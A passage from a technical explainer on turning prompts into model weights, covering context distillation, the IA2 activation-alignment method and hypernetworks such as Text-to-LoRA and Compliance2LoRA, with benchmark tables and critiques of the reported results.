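The distilled models kept between 35% and 112% of each prompt's gain, and 87% of the six gains combined. The 35% figure is unreliable because that prompt added only 3.4 points, and each test used about 500 items and one training run. The method can also fail completely. In FrozenLake, a navigation game, hints in the prompt raised Qwen3-4B's win rate from 65.6% to 75.8%, but the distilled model won only 63.8% of games, less than the original model without hints.

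Ye and colleagues tested the same three models on the same collection of medical questions and got better results for distillation, with every distilled model scoring 4 to 10 points higher than the live prompt. The results differ mostly because their prompts scored about 7 to 9 points lower than those of Wang and colleagues. The distilled models' scores were fairly close in the two studies (76.7% and 77.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, for example). Some of a distilled model's score must therefore come from practice on many requests of the same kind, which a live prompt does not provide. A general assistant would probably benefit less from this practice because it gets requests of every kind.

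Surprisingly, the last column of the table shows that restoring the prompt lowered accuracy in four of the six cases. On Llama-3.2-3B, it turned 15.7% of the correct medical answers into wrong ones. The loss constrains only what the student does without the prompt, so its behaviour with the prompt can drift. Wang and colleagues add a second term that penalises any difference between the student's behaviour with and without the prompt, which requires one more forward pass per training step. This term cut the 15.7% to 1.6% and raised accuracy with the prompt to 75.3%.

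A developer who distils a prompt should therefore check that no copy of it remains in the software. These experiments restored only the original prompt, so they did not test whether a distilled model also performs badly with new text, such as one customer's details.

### Copying the activations

Two models can produce the same output but compute it differently. In IA2 (September 2025, revised March 2026), Mishra, Khashabi and Liu looked for such a difference between prompting and SFT. They gave Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models the same examples, either in the prompt or as training data for a LoRA adapter, and recorded the output of every attention layer while the models answered 100 test questions.

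They compared the two sets of activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The two sets were most alike near the first and last layers and differed in the middle, where a model would be expected to combine information from all the examples. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that a model with examples in its prompt internally does the equivalent of fine-tuning. These measurements are evidence against this in real language models.

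IA2 (short for ICL activation alignment) uses the prompted activations as a training target. With $N$ examples, it works as follows:

1. For each example, the software puts the other $N-1$ in the prompt. The model writes its own answer to the remaining request, and the software records the activations $A_{\text{ICL}}$ at each answer token.
2. The model processes the same request and answer without the other examples, which gives activations $A$. Training adjusts the adapter to reduce the squared difference $\sum_i \lVert A^i - A^i_{\text{ICL}} \rVert^2$.
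3. Ordinary SFT on the correct answers then continues from that adapter.

Storing the activations for a 200-token answer from Qwen3-4B takes about 37 MB at 2 bytes per number, since the model has 36 attention layers with outputs of width 2,560. Storing them for 1,000 such answers would take 37 GB.

Mishra and colleagues trained more than 13,000 models and tested them on 12 benchmarks of sentiment, news topics, reasoning, science and mathematics. Where the answer was a single token, they also measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The software sorts the answers into groups $b$ by confidence and computes

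$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\big|$$

A score of 0.3 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 30 percentage points on average. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base with four examples were:

| Test | Live prompt | SFT | Activation step only | Activation step, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token answers, accuracy | 59.3% | 58.5% | 61.3% | 67.7% |
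| Single-token answers, calibration error | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| School mathematics | 76.4% | 70.9% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| Algebra | 60.4% | 50.4% | 47.8% | 55.3% |
| Science, written answers | 37.5% | 35.0% | 6.9% | 40.8% |

The first two rows are averages over 11 pairings of training and test data. The activation step clearly improves SFT when examples are scarce. With 16 examples, the gain in accuracy was still statistically significant for single-token answers but no longer for written ones.

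Some of the gain may come from a weak baseline. With eight examples, SFT alone brought Llama-3.2-1B to only 53.5% on the two-way sentiment test, while the activation step followed by SFT reached 90.4%. Training stopped once the loss on a few held-out examples had not fallen for five steps, which may be too soon for an adapter that starts at zero. The adapters also covered only attention matrices, the placement that did worse in Thinking Machines Lab's experiments.

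Mishra and colleagues also argue that SFT alone practically cannot reach the weights that the activation step finds, because the two kinds of adapter change the model in almost perpendicular directions. This is weak evidence, since two unrelated rank-8 changes to a matrix with thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular by chance.

The full method saves the tokens that the live prompt uses for examples, but it is somewhat less well calibrated. It also scored lower in mathematics, by 6.6 points with two school problems as examples and by 1.2 points with eight. The method could also use URIAL's prefix as the prompt, but the benchmarks cover narrow tasks and not open-ended chat, so they give little idea of how well it would preserve an assistant's style or refusals.

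### Adapters written from a description

All these methods need a new training run for each prompt. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, can avoid this. In *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025), a user describes a task in ordinary language, and the hypernetwork produces the matrices $A$ and $B$ of an adapter for that task in one pass. *Doc-to-LoRA* applies the idea to information in a document.

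The saving comes only after someone has trained the hypernetwork on many tasks, so the approach makes sense for a company that needs many adapters but little sense for one that needs a single assistant. A live prompt is also more precise, because the model can attend to every word of it. A generated adapter can reflect only what the hypernetwork has learned to extract from a description, so it is most likely to miss unusual instructions.

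*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, July 2026) presents a hypernetwork for safety rules. It is intended for a service whose customers need different rules depending on their location, age or preferences. Eight policies, on subjects such as privacy, violence and misinformation, can form 256 combinations, too many to train a separate model for each.

A frozen model first turns the text of each policy into a list of numbers. Attention layers combine these lists, and a mask leaves out policies the customer does not want. A small network then generates a rank-32 adapter from the result. Every layer of the language model shares the same adapter matrices, so the network only needs to generate matrices for one layer.

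The training data comes from a prompted teacher, as in context distillation. For each harmful request, a reasoning model writes four responses: with the relevant policy in its prompt, with no policies, with all of them, and with all except the relevant one. The hypernetwork learns to generate adapters that reproduce the response matching the mask. It then goes through a round of preference training. For example, when the privacy policy is on, the preferred response to a request for someone's address is the one written with that policy. When the policy is off, the preference is reversed.

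With all policies on, the adapters made the two test models slightly safer than the live prompt did:

| Method | Safe answers, 1.5B model | Safe answers, 7B model | Average tokens per request, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policies | 70.8% | 80.0% | |
| Policies in the prompt | 87.5% | 93.6% | 2,082 |
| Separate fine-tuned model | 84.5% | 97.0% | 633 |
| Compliance2LoRA | 90.1% | 97.6% | 577 |

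The lead over the live prompt is doubtful. The paper gives the same two figures, 87.5% and 93.6%, for a different experiment, so one pair may be a copying error. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this measure. The main experiments measure only safety and how often the models reason about each policy, so they do not test Pathmanathan and Huang's claim that the method does not sacrifice task performance.

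The token saving of about 72% is more convincing, although prompt caching would provide much of the same saving for a fixed set of policies. The generated adapters also differ between customers, so the server has to keep them unmerged, which slows generation.

Switching policies off only partly worked. The training data had no examples with exactly two policies switched off, so Pathmanathan and Huang tested pairs to see whether the hypernetwork could handle new combinations. On the 7-billion-weight model, removing the misinformation and privacy policies cut the number of responses that reasoned about misinformation from 266 to 61 and the number that reasoned about privacy from 172 to 81. Removing both policies from the prompt instead cut these numbers less, from 226 to 85 and from 148 to 86. In categories such as violence, the model often stayed just as safe with the policy off, because its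 earlier training had taught it to refuse.

These tests recombine policies that the hypernetwork saw in training. A customer can put an entirely new rule in a prompt and use it at once. Compliance2LoRA has not been tested on turning such a rule into a working adapter without further training, and it probably could not do so reliably after learning from so few policies.
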